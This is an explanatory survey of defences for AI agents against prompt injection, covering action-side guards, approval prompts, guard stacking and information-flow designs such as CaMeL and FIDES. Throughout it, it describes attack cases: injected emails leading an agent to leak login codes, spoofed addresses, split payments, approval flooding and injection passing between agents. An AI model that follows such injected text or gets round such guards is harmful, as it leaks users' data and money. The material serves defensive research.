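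The delay argument depends on how slow the guard is. If one check takes g seconds, checking n calls takes n × g seconds, while checking only the reply takes g. The paper emphasises that its guards produce their first token in under a second, but the guards write an analysis before the verdict. A complete answer therefore takes about 5–10 seconds, estimated by multiplying the number of tokens by the time per token. At 9 seconds per check, a task with 50 calls would take an extra seven and a half minutes if the guard checked every call.

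Llama Guard, an older safety classifier from Meta, takes about 0.1 seconds to check a call. It could check all 50 calls in about 5 seconds, roughly the time the smallest AgentDoG model takes to produce one answer.

The paper compares the guards on three sets of cases, using OpenClaw as the agent. The table shows how many unsafe replies reached the user.

| Test set | Cases | No guard | Qwen3Guard, 4B | Llama Guard, 8B | AgentDoG, 0.8B | AgentDoG, 4B |
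|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety (finance) | 16 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| AgentHazard (leaked instructions and tool details) | 260 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 76 | 70 |
| CIK-Bench (selected cases) | 35 | 33 | 32 | 14 | 30 | 15 |

The larger AgentDoG model was clearly better on the biggest set, but it still let through 70 of 109 unsafe replies. On the other two sets, it did about as well as the much faster Llama Guard. The comparison gives no false-alarm rate.

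The main objection to checking only the reply is that the agent's earlier tool calls have already taken effect. Blocking the reply does not recall an email or reverse a payment. The AgentDoG paper accepts this limit by testing only cases it considers preventable at the reply. It excludes many CIK-Bench attacks because the harm came earlier.

Even some of the remaining cases are doubtful. ClawSafety counts a case as unsafe if the reply indicates that the agent has completed a harmful financial action. If the agent really has moved the money, blocking the reply only prevents the user from finding out. A guard that checks the reply should instead report what the agent did, so that the user can try to undo it.

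The argument for a single check still holds for agents whose earlier steps cannot cause lasting harm or leak data. One example is an assistant that answers questions from company documents and cannot browse the web, send messages or save memories. Another is a coding agent that works on an isolated copy of a project with no network access, if nothing leaves the copy until the guard approves it. A third is an agent that only drafts emails for the user to send.

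For other agents, a developer can reduce the delay by running the slow guard only before calls with lasting effects and before the reply. If 2 of the 50 calls send or change something, the guard runs three times and adds 27 seconds instead of seven and a half minutes. The guard can safely skip the other calls only if they cannot leak data, so any web requests among them still need a fast check on the address.

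## Experiments on guards that check each action

An action-side guard checks a tool call after the model proposes it and before the program runs it, so it can stop an email or a payment. The designs differ mostly in how much judgement they need. The simplest compare the call with written rules, others use a language model to work out what the call is for, and some leave the decision to a person. All of them have gaps because a guard checks only the actions that pass through it, as Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) note in *guardscope*.

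### Fixed rules over tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for example that a Slack message may go only to Alice. The guard blocks any call that no rule allows. Ordinary code does the matching, so no wording in an email can make the guard allow a call that breaks the rules.

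The difficulty is writing the rules, since a list loose enough for every task would be too loose for any one of them. Progent has a language model write a policy from the user's request and propose a revision after each tool result. By then the model has read the stranger's text, so the revisions need a check of their own. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a revision takes effect automatically when

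A(Pᵢ) ⊆ A(Pᵢ₋₁)

which means that it adds no permissions. A revision that expands the set needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. In the mailbox example, the request for a summary leads to a policy that allows fetching mail. If the stranger's message tricks the model into adding a rule for sending mail, the solver detects the expansion and the program holds it for approval.

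Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that Progent preserved utility on both benchmarks. To imitate a careless user, they had the program approve every policy expansion, so the solver contributed nothing to these results. The low rates show only that the policy-writing model seldom proposed a harmful rule. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions needed review.

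For the AgentDojo test, the researchers also let the agent use all the read-only tools they considered non-sensitive. That default can be risky, because a read-only tool that makes web requests can leak data.

Zhao and colleagues wrote some of the rules by hand for their two-layer defence of OpenClaw, which combines a pattern filter with a gate on tool calls. Without the defence, 46 of the 169 LivePI attacks succeeded on GPT-5.3-Codex. With it, none did. To measure the burden on ordinary work, they ran 123 everyday tasks from PinchBench, another set of tests for OpenClaw. The agent made 899 tool calls, of which the gate sent 8 for review and blocked 1.

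This is weak evidence that the defence would stop other attacks. The researchers added seven rules for the kinds of resources that LivePI's attackers target, such as wallet credentials, and tested only one model. For the 0% figure, they also counted a call as stopped if the gate sent it to a person, which assumes the person will refuse it. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the defence gives general protection.

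The low interruption rate should be treated with similar caution because the seven rules do not cover many of the tools that PinchBench uses. Someone who often makes payments or changes server settings would probably see more interruptions. The rate is also measured per call, so the share of tasks interrupted could be higher. Nine interruptions could affect up to nine of the 123 tasks, or about 7%.

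### Limiting the tools

The tool filter from the AgentDojo comparison needs less detail than a policy because it only sets which tools the agent may use. For example, an agent that has to summarize mail gets no tool for sending mail.

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the one in that comparison, the filter reduced attack success from 27.2% to 4.9% and benign utility from 68.0% to 61.9%. The filter's main limit is that it doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, so if the task requires sending one email, the agent can send any email to anyone. The filter also requires the model to foresee the whole task, which is hard when the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list it has not yet opened.

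### Asking a model what a call is for

Task Shield, the guard that Jia and colleagues built, judges whether a call serves the user's request instead of whether it looks harmful. A language model extracts the user's goals t₁, t₂ and so on. For each later instruction or tool call e, it gives a score c(e, tⱼ) between 0 and 1 for how much e contributes to each goal, and the guard adds up the scores:

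C(e) = Σⱼ c(e, tⱼ)

If a call's total contribution to the user's goals is zero, the guard stops the call and reminds the agent of those goals. For example, if the user asks for a summary of their mail, fetching the mail contributes to that goal, but sending a login code to a stranger does not. The guard applies the same test to instructions in tool results, so it is partly an input-side guard.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced attack success from 47.7% to 2.1%, and benign utility rose from 69.1% to 73.2%. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 27.2% to 2.2% and benign utility stayed at 68.0%. The researchers ran each task once and used the same model as agent and guard. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the guard could try to manipulate the scoring model. A threshold of zero is lenient, because a harmful call will pass if the model scores it as even slightly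 helpful to the user.

A guard that only blocks actions can also keep the user from getting the legitimate part of the task done. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to choose between "proceed", "refuse" and "update". If it chooses "update", the guard explains the problem and the agent revises its plan, for example by dropping the email to the stranger and finishing the summary.

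They tested it on indirect injections from Agent Security Bench with GPT-5.1 as the agent. Attack success fell from 27.4% to 11.4%, and the agent completed 72.8% of the users' tasks, up from 70.4%. Another guard model in the same framework reduced attack success further, to 3.5%, but task completion fell to 52.3%. The benchmark gives the agent the attacker's tools, which probably inflates the attack rates, though this affects both guards.

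### Looking for the text behind a call

*MELON* (2025) avoids asking a model for an opinion. At each step, the program runs the agent a second time on the same tool results, with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If the agent proposes nearly the same call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user. The program keeps a list H of the calls from the masked runs and raises an alarm if any current call c is similar enough to one of them:

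sim(c, h) > θ for some h in H

where θ is a chosen threshold. In the mailbox example, an agent that has never seen the request for a summary but still tries to send the login code must be following the stranger.

This reasoning fails when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, the agent may propose the same legitimate calls in the masked run because the list includes those tasks. The comparison can also miss an injection that only alters a call the user wanted, because the agent may never make that call without the user's request.

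Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, also look for the text that caused a call, but they start from a prediction. Each time the agent proposes a call, it names one to three tools it expects to use next. If the next call uses a different tool, the guard searches earlier tool results for the passage responsible. Let f be the tool the agent chose and g the most likely of the predicted tools. For each relevant passage s, a small model calculates

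Δ(s) = [ℓ(f) − ℓ₋ₛ(f)] − [ℓ(g) − ℓ₋ₛ(g)]

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the words in a tool's name given the full history, and ℓ₋ₛ is the same quantity with passage s removed. A positive Δ means that the passage favoured the unexpected tool over the expected one. If the agent uses a tool it predicted, the guard instead traces the call's arguments to the passages they came from.

A separate model then reads the suspicious passages along with the user's request. If it confirms an injection, the program removes only those passages and the agent tries again. In the mailbox example, this would remove the stranger's instruction but keep the colleague's message about the meeting. The extra work increased the time per task from 54 to 106 seconds.

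### Several guards under the same conditions

The original results are hard to compare because they come from different models and attacks. Wang and colleagues ran some of these guards with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo and on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. AgentDyn has 60 longer tasks, in which third parties sometimes give instructions that the agent should follow.

| Guard | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success |
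|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 33.9% | 46.7% | 51.1% |
| Progent | 60.8% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| Tool filter | 62.9% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| ActGuard | 68.0% | 0.4% | 48.3% | 2.1% |

On AgentDyn, the agent completed 28 of the 60 tasks without a guard, but only four with Progent and four with the tool filter. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to restrictions set before the agent knows what the task will involve. When they had GPT-4o-mini plan whole tasks in advance, its plans were reliable only 10% of the time, compared with 66% for predictions made one step ahead.

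The comparison favours its authors' own guard, and some of their other results are odd. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, repeating the user's request reduced benign utility on AgentDyn from 70% to 15%. Such a small change should not do that much damage, so a problem in the test setup may have lowered the competing guards' scores on that model.

In *Defense Composer*, Chen and colleagues tested only guards built by others. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, with 40 ordinary tasks and 240 attacks per guard.

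| Guard | Benign utility | Attack success | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 1.0× |
| Tool filter | 52.5% | 4.2% | 1.0× |
| Task Shield | 57.5% | 0.8% | 3.8× |
| MELON | 50.0% | 0% | 1.5× |

The guards differ from one another by at most three ordinary tasks out of 40, which could easily be chance. But all of them lose more than 20 percentage points, which is too much to be chance and contradicts Jia and colleagues' finding that Task Shield does not reduce utility. Protection in these tests is fairly consistent across papers, but a guard's effect on ordinary work seems to depend heavily on the model and on how developers connect the guard to the agent.

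### Three hard cases

The mailbox example is easy for action-side guards because a request for a summary gives the agent no reason to send anything. Small changes to the request make the example much harder.

Suppose the user asks the agent to answer all three messages, so one reply has to go to the stranger. If that reply contains the login code, the harmful call is the same kind of call the task requires. It uses a permitted tool and goes to a permitted recipient, and a model may well classify it as serving the user's request. To catch it, the guard has to inspect the body of the message and apply a rule that login codes must not leave the mailbox.

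AgentDojo's Banking suite, where payments are part of the ordinary work, provides some evidence of this difficulty. In Jia and colleagues' GPT-4o results, attacks got past Task Shield 6.3% of the time in Banking and 0.4% in Workspace. They got past the tool filter 11.1% of the time in Banking and 4.2% in Workspace. Without a guard, attacks succeeded about 1.5 times as often in Banking as in Workspace, which is too small a difference to explain either gap.

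Now suppose the user asks the agent to email the summary to a colleague. A permitted call with bad arguments would send it to someone else. Jia and colleagues give an example that is easy to catch, in which the user names Alice and the agent writes to Bob. The error is hard to detect if the user says to use the new address in the colleague's latest message, and the stranger has sent a message in the colleague's name. The tool and the purpose are both right, and the address comes from the kind of place the user mentioned, so the guard needs an independent record, such as a contact list, to detect the error.

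When Wang and colleagues switched off ActGuard's argument checks, attack success on one AgentDyn suite rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. Chen and colleagues used a model to search for attacks on three combinations of guards. Many of the attacks it found looked like ordinary data, such as billing details or contact links.

A tool call whose arguments look correct may still be harmful in combination with earlier calls. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the facts needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, in the tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attack that split a payment into small amounts always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when it had one.

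In the third hard case, the attack does harm without another tool call. The user asks for a summary, and the stranger's text leads the agent to report that the colleague's meeting is cancelled. The agent's only call, to fetch the mail, was legitimate. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not address attacks that change only the agent's text. Task Shield also checks what the agent writes, but a false statement about a meeting still looks like part of a summary. An input-side guard is a better defence here, and showing the user the original message beside the summary would also help.

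### When to ask a person

A person can settle some of these cases because they have information the guard lacks, such as whether a colleague has really changed address. But the confirmation dialogs in the GitHub and WhatsApp attacks did not prevent the leaks. It is hard to find direct measurements of how often people approve an agent's calls without reading them, and the indirect evidence is discouraging.

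*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some overlap. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they do not show what share of all approvals are careless. People may stop reading prompts because, without automatic approval, they had to answer hundreds per session, and a prompt often showed a command without explaining what it would do to their files.

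*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A program that learns its rules from past approvals could therefore turn a tired user's careless approvals into lasting rules.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to users approving calls themselves was often automatic review by a language model, over which they had little or no control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automatic reviewers missed some cases of agents exceeding their permissions when the user's instructions were ambiguous.

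An attacker can also exploit fatigue by causing a flood of approval prompts. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, flooding a simulated approver worked every time when the number of prompts was unlimited, and 45–60% of the time when it was capped. The paper also simulated users who become more likely to approve with each prompt. The safest policy depended on how quickly the researchers assumed people tire, so the simulation does not identify a best number of prompts. The paper concludes that reducing prompts helps only if the remaining ones are for the calls that matter.

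A guard should ask the user to approve a call if its effects are hard to undo, the guard cannot decide whether to allow it, and the user probably knows the answer. Examples include a payment to a new account and an email with private data to an address the user has never written to. Fetching mail does not need approval. If the agent tries to send a login code when the user asked only for a summary, the guard can block the call without asking. LivePI's gate requested review about once every 15 ordinary tasks, and people might still read the prompts at that rate.

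Memory writes also deserve attention when the agent has been reading strangers' text. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, the policy allowed a memory write without asking for approval whenever the agent said the user had requested it, and the attack succeeded under every approval design. An injected agent can make the same claim, so the program should check the user's own messages for the request instead.

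The prompt must give the user enough information to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in working products show a raw command on one line, while more informative previews mainly accompany file edits. For the mailbox, a useful prompt would show the full address, indicate that the user has never written to it, and display the message with the login code highlighted. If the user approves, the program must send exactly that message. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs.

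### Stacking guards

The benefit of combining guards depends on whether they miss the same attacks:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If two guards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If the second guard misses half of the attacks that get past the first, together they miss 5%. If both miss the same attacks, they still miss 10%. Independence is more plausible for a classifier that reads the email and a fixed rule about recipients than for two guards that ask the same model similar questions.

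False alarms accumulate as well. If each guard wrongly stops 10% of ordinary tasks, independent errors would stop 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether two guards fail independently. Of their 240 standard attacks, 32 succeeded with no guard, 27 with delimiters and 10 with a tool filter. If the two guards failed independently, about 8 attacks (32 × 27/32 × 10/32) should have succeeded against both together. Only one did, so the pair stopped more attacks than independent guards would have.

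The pair lost that advantage against attacks designed for it, which still succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 18% against the unguarded agent. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that both guards miss, so multiplying the guards' miss rates from fixed tests will make a stack look safer than it is.

Most pairs gained little even against the standard attacks. Chen and colleagues tested 13 pairs that combined a guard on text with a tool filter or Task Shield. Attack success averaged 1.7%, only 0.5 percentage points lower than with the stronger guard in each pair alone. Benign utility averaged 16 points lower than with the guard in each pair that better preserved it. Two action-side guards can also interfere with each other. With MELON and the tool filter together, the agent completed 25% of ordinary tasks, about half as many as with either one alone.

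One reason is that one guard can remove information another guard needs. In one task, the user asked the agent to post a message in the Slack channel with the most members. The agent read the membership lists and chose the right channel, but Task Shield blocked the message because it had not received the lists and could not verify the choice. The agent completed the task in three repeated runs when the researchers gave Task Shield the lists, and Task Shield blocked the message again when they withheld only the lists. This can happen with Task Shield alone, but it is harder to fix in a stack of guards, because an earlier guard that shortens or cleans the tool results may already have deleted the information Task Shield needs.

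Guards can also remove evidence of what the user wanted. The same task specified the exact text of the message, but another guard paraphrased the request before Task Shield received it. The agent then posted the paraphrase, and Task Shield could check it only against the altered request. Keeping the original request available in that four-guard stack raised benign utility from 32.5% to 40.0% and reduced attack success from 0.4% to zero. In a banking task, one guard added a reminder of the user's request to each tool result, and the next guard deleted all 13 reminders.

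Chen and colleagues turned such findings into 11 rules, such as preserving the user's original words and leaving file numbers unchanged. A coding agent running GPT-6 Astra then used the rules to repair six pairs of guards that had not been used to write them. Benign utility rose from 66.7% to 100%, compared with 85.4% when the coding agent had only the guards' source code. The test used only eight tasks, and no attack had succeeded even before the repairs. The test therefore shows that developers can recover much of the work a badly connected stack prevents, but not that the repaired stacks are safer.

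## What can be proved about separating untrusted text from actions

The success rates reported so far depend on which attacks the researchers tried, and adaptive attackers often did better. Some designs instead come with a guarantee that holds for any text an attacker could write, but it covers only some kinds of harm and depends on assumptions about the rest of the system.

### Limits on three powers

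The simplest approach limits what one agent can access and do, without analysing text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises people who mix tools from different sources never to combine private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out in one agent, because an attacker needs all three to steal data. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security.

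Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. In one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change state or communicate externally must have a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email agent. If the agent handles untrusted input and private data, it can read all mail but can send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. If it has private data and can send freely, it reads mail only from trusted senders. If it handles untrusted input and can send freely, it works in a test environment without real data.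 An agent can also switch from one pair of capabilities to another during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Both rules are easy to apply but coarse. The trifecta covers only data theft, so an agent that satisfies Willison's rule could still delete files on a stranger's orders. Meta's rule also covers changes an agent makes, but someone has to decide which systems count as sensitive. For example, an agent that posts on a public forum may have no private data, but a stranger could still make it post links to a fraudulent site. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in the agent's answers, and that it can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

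The rules can also be too strict. A mail agent has properties A and B as soon as it opens the mailbox, so it then needs approval to email a new recipient, even if the user dictated the whole message and the address. To send that message safely without approval, the program has to track which text influenced which call.

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control does this tracking. The program attaches labels to data and works out the label of anything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If the agent combines x and y into z, then:

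integrity(z) = T if x and y are both T, and U otherwise

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A language model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, because it is hard to tell which parts influenced the output. One email from a stranger therefore makes the whole context and every later tool call the model generates untrusted.

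The program checks two rules before a tool call. The integrity rule allows a call with consequences only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. A finer version requires a trusted recipient but accepts a message body that contains untrusted text. The confidentiality rule allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may already read it:

recipients ⊆ readers(data)

The confidentiality rule alone does not prevent injection. A stranger's text could still make the agent send a message, but only to people with permission to read the data in it.

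### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that their system can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two data stores, d₁ and d₂, contain the same public data but different secrets. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run of the agent. Explicit secrecy requires that

if public(d₁) = public(d₂), then public(g(d₁)) = public(g(d₂))

The same calls produce the same public data whatever the secrets are, so the calls cannot have copied a secret into that data.

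The property does not cover what an observer can learn from the choice of calls. An agent that reads a private test result and then books a heart specialist reveals something about the result, even if the booking contains none of the result's text. Preventing this would require banning almost every public action after the agent has read a secret, so Costa and colleagues settle for the weaker property. They also leave out clues such as timing and the length of network messages.

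*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines a second guarantee, control-flow integrity, as confining the agent's actions to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The plan fixes which tools the agent may call, in what order and under what conditions. Untrusted data can determine which of the planned branches the agent takes, but it cannot add a new branch.

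Both guarantees assume that the user, the planning model, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the tools' code are trustworthy, that the labels are correct, and that the rules are sensible. They therefore do not cover direct injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and the WhatsApp attack, which replaced a tool description, would not disprove them. They also do not cover cases where the planning model misunderstands the user without an attacker being involved.

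### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines labels with Willison's earlier proposal to split the agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not read any mail, web pages or files.
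2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores their results as variables, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. If the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a name or a summary, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. The answer becomes another variable.
4. The interpreter records where each variable came from and who may read it, and passes this record on to any value derived from it.
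5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

An injection can still corrupt the second model's output, but the only effect is a wrong value in a variable. The last two steps are necessary because a wrong value, such as the wrong recipient for a payment, can do harm even in a correctly chosen call.

### The mailbox example in CaMeL

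For the request to summarize the unread mail, the planning model might write this program, in which `reader` is the model without tools:

```
mail = fetch_unread()
summary = reader("Summarize these messages", mail)
show(summary)
```

The stranger's request to forward the login code reaches only `reader`, which cannot send mail. The plan contains no send call and nothing in the mailbox can add one, so there is no call to refuse.

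Now take the harder case from the previous section, in which the agent must also email the summary to the colleague's new address and the stranger has written in the colleague's name. The plan needs two more lines:

```
address = reader("Find the colleague's new address", mail)
send(address, summary)
```

The decision to send is trusted because it comes from the user. But the address comes from an email, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient refuses the send call. It would refuse the call even if `reader` had found the colleague's real address, because the two addresses have the same label. If the user types the address instead, the call passes this policy.

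The confidentiality rule could still block it. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. The summary draws on mail from the colleague, the online service and the stranger, and only the user may read all three messages. The rule therefore blocks sending the summary to the colleague, even if it mentions only the meeting and not the code.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, avoid this by letting a message out if it satisfies either rule. The user asked for the summary to go to the colleague, so the call passes the integrity rule and the program sends the summary. This is more convenient, but if the stranger's text has led `reader` to include the login code in the summary, the colleague receives the code.

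### FIDES and the design patterns

Costa and colleagues' agent, FIDES, also stores untrusted results in variables and uses a second model that has no tools. Its planner chooses each step after the previous one has run, instead of writing the whole program at the start. The planner can also read a variable's contents, which makes its context untrusted and limits what it may do next.

In the mailbox example, suppose the planner opens the stranger's message and then proposes forwarding the login code. The program refuses, both because the planner made the decision in an untrusted context and because the stranger has no permission to read the service's message.

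FIDES can sometimes get the information it needs without exposing the planner to the full text. For example, a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner has the second model check the emails and answer only "yes" or "no". A policy can allow the planner to act on this answer because a single bit is very unlikely to carry an injection. The second model then extracts the date and participants, and the program passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planner. A stranger could still send a fake meeting request, and a policy that required trusted arguments would block real requests as well as fake ones.

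*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to apply the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never reads their results | The choice of action, if the attacker writes the request |
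| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before reading any results | The arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a limited answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted results only as named variables | The contents of the variables |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program before any tool runs | The values that the program passes along |
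| Context minimization | The program removes the user's prompt before the model writes the reply | The step that used the prompt |

CaMeL is an example of "code, then execute", and FIDES extends the dual LLM pattern. The narrower patterns can be enough for an agent with one job. If an agent uses map-reduce to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, the most a malicious file can do is get itself classified as an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they accept agents that cannot do every task.

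### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL and FIDES are designed to prevent an agent from following instructions in a file, even when the user wants it to. If a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list, CaMeL's planner has to write the program without knowing what is on the list. FIDES can open the list, but its integrity rule then blocks any item that involves a consequential call.

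Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's user tasks by whether the correct tool calls depend on what the agent reads. Their percentages imply that they do in about 20 of the 97 tasks. The share is 5% in Workspace and roughly 43% in Banking and Slack. Many of the Banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

A planner can prepare for some possibilities with conditional branches, but an attacker may then choose the branch by supplying false information. For example, if a plan changes the user's password whenever the second model reports a suspicious transaction, a misleading payment description could trigger the change. Control-flow integrity still holds, because the password change was in the plan.

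### Wrong and missing labels

Labels can be wrong from the start. Chang and colleagues describe a company that labels all internal mail as trusted, so rules against untrusted text would not restrict an instruction sent by an employee.

In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. With those labels and the policy checks, they found no successful attack that broke a policy. Developers of real agents don't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so the test gives little evidence of how often real labels would be wrong.

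Labels can also get lost when the agent saves text to its memory. To prevent this, Costa and colleagues' formal model gives anything a tool writes to storage the combined label of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. A note copied from a stranger's email would then still be untrusted in the next session. This only works if the memory saves the label along with the text and every program that loads the text handles it according to that label.

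Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the same problem between agents. They built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One searched a database, another sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The user asked the team to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but a database entry contained an attacker's instruction. The coordinator inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

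The researchers then proved that any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted text breaks control-flow integrity, provided the agents are free to include what they read in their requests and replies. If a parent agent reads untrusted text and includes it in a request to a child agent, the child's plan depends on that text. If the child reads the text first, it can return it to the parent, which may include it in a second request to the child.

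The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each request separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool result out of the instructions. Averaged over five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so these attacks are a weak test for a current model, and the proof is better evidence for the repair than the 0% result.

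### False content in a permitted action

These designs protect the choice of actions better than the truth of what the agent writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email today's schedule to a manager. A malicious calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add another tool call, but it can change the body of the email however the attacker likes. Costa and colleagues note that an injected email can make FIDES produce an empty summary.

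In the mailbox example, CaMeL cannot stop the stranger's text from making `reader` report that the colleague's meeting is cancelled. Also requiring outgoing messages to contain only trusted content would prevent the agent from sending that report, but the agent could then no longer send anyone a summary of ordinary mail. The label can at least show the user that the summary includes text from a stranger.

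How researchers treat such cases affects their results. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks on. Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks the benchmark had counted against any of their planners and excluded those in which the program had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or only text had changed. That left none for FIDES. These exclusions are fair in a test of the policies, but a user who received an altered answer might still consider the attack successful.

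### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL completed far fewer ordinary tasks than the unguarded agent in the earlier AgentDojo comparison, and Costa and colleagues measured a similar drop in completed tasks for FIDES with GPT-4o. Their basic agent reads every result directly, so the policy checks restrict it as soon as it reads untrusted text.

| Suite | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
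|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of suites | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Hiding text in variables lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. It did not help in Travel, where the policies already permit most of the necessary calls and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables correctly. With o1, a model trained to reason before answering, FIDES completed 68% of Travel tasks instead of 41%.

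The drop in task completion is even smaller with newer models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion for those two models by less than one additional point. The researchers had to document the format of every tool's results in advance, because the planner writes code to process results it has never seen. They also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the figures don't include refusals like the one over the colleague's address.

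The arrangement of the agents also affects how much utility is lost. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analyses arrangements without running a language model. It reports that more densely connected systems lose less utility, and that some features of the network correlate strongly with the loss (up to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair because many real agents without such guarantees have to ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore count how many tasks an agent completes without any approval. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that asks each time completed 24.3% of tasks this way. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives the planner information about the labels and policies, so the planner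 can avoid steps that would need approval. It reached 59.1%.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten separate calls. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8 over the whole benchmark) and completed nearly as many tasks. But endorsing a list also makes any item an attacker has added to it trusted. If the user cannot see that item, as in the Azure DevOps attack, the endorsement removes the protection. The experiments did not test this, since they assumed that people approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones.

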